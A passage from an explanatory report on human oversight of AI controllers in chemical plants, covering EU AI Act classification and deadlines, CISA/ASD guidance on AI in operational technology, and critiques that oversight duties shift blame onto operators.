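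The safe-stop requirement is especially relevant to handoffs. If the Act applied to the AI at Yokkaichi, a stop button that left an operator to adjust two valves by hand would be hard to defend unless the operator could still adjust them.

A chemical plant's AI could count as high-risk by either of two routes. The first is a list of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page names safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but not chemical production. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls this route a "narrow gateway". An AI safety component for a chemical site's boiler might qualify if the boiler also heats nearby homes, but one for an ordinary distillation column would not.

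The other route is product-safety law, which covers pressure equipment, machinery and equipment for explosive atmospheres. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) sets out two conditions. The AI must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the law must require an outside body to assess that product.

Software that exists only to save energy can still be a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. The Commission gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently, which counts as a safety component if a malfunction could cause an explosion or produce carbon monoxide. By the same reasoning, an AI that could overpressurise a reactor might count.

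But the Commission also says the danger has to be more than theoretical. A company could argue that an independent trip would stop the reactor before an AI failure harmed anyone. If regulators accepted this, a good safety system would take the AI outside Article 14, even though an operator might still have to take over from it many times before the trip acted. The Commission notes that its draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

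Companies also have more time to comply than the Act first gave them. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the deadline for the infrastructure route from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI in regulated products is now 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* lists machinery as a special case under the amendment, so the May draft guidelines may need revising on that point.

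### Guidance on AI in operational technology

The most direct official advice on AI in control systems is voluntary and comes from cybersecurity agencies. In December 2025, the American agency CISA, its Australian counterpart (ASD's ACSC) and seven other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the equipment and software that control physical processes.

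CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend limiting AI's active control of such equipment unless a person is involved. They warn that when AI acts directly on a process, problems can escalate before operators notice. They suggest that a safety threshold, a change of state or a reading from another sensor should trigger a requirement for a person to step in. They also say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Whether this rules out the reasoning model in Alhazmi's experiment depends on what counts as a safety decision. The model could not override the plant's automatic shutdown, but it did choose how to respond to dangerous upsets.

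The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They advise companies to maintain those skills and to teach staff to check the AI against other evidence, including what they can see, hear or feel at the equipment. An operator trained this way might have questioned the level reading at Texas City. The agencies also want the AI to be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control, and companies to plan for running without it.

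This is good advice, but it leaves out how much practice operators need and how to test whether they can take over. The agencies also say that human oversight keeps people trained for emergencies, which is only partly true. Operators practice diagnosis when they work out a response themselves, but they may get very little practice when they approve the AI's choice. They may also approve a wrong action, as the life-support experiment showed.

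### Does a duty to oversee reduce risk?

Critics argue that oversight rules can make a person responsible for a system they cannot control. Ben Green, who studied rules for government algorithms, objects that such rules assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the rules let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but this person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

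Wilson and colleagues add evidence that putting a person in charge does not necessarily improve decisions. They cite a review of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination did worse in decision tasks, and when the AI was better than the person. Few of these tasks would have resembled running a chemical plant, where an operator may have to act because the AI has stopped working.

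The argument about blame applies more directly. A company that installs an AI controller and writes "the operator remains responsible" in its procedures could point to the operator's mistakes after an accident, as BP did after Texas City. That wording would shift blame to the operator without making it any easier for them to take over from the AI.

A duty can also help the operator if it makes the employer provide what oversight requires. US nuclear rules require control-room operators to demonstrate their response to abnormal events every year. Bridges reports that one plant therefore gives each operator about 200 hours of refresher training a year, including about 60 hours to demonstrate their skill. Few chemical companies would give operators that much time voluntarily. LOPA can have a similar effect because a company that can't show its operators have enough time loses the credit and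 has to pay for another layer.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users. They want developers to design software that helps people regain awareness, and employers to rotate staff, teach them to recognise fatigue and preserve their skills. They focus mainly on AI agents for office work and programming, but plant operators need the same support. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act already divide responsibility similarly, though they don't say how much time or practice is enough.

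Companies can also reduce such duties to paperwork. American law requires them to certify every year that their operating procedures are current and accurate. Managers at Texas City certified theirs while crews routinely departed from the startup procedure. An inspector would learn more by picking a night-shift operator, switching off the AI during a simulated upset, and timing the takeover.
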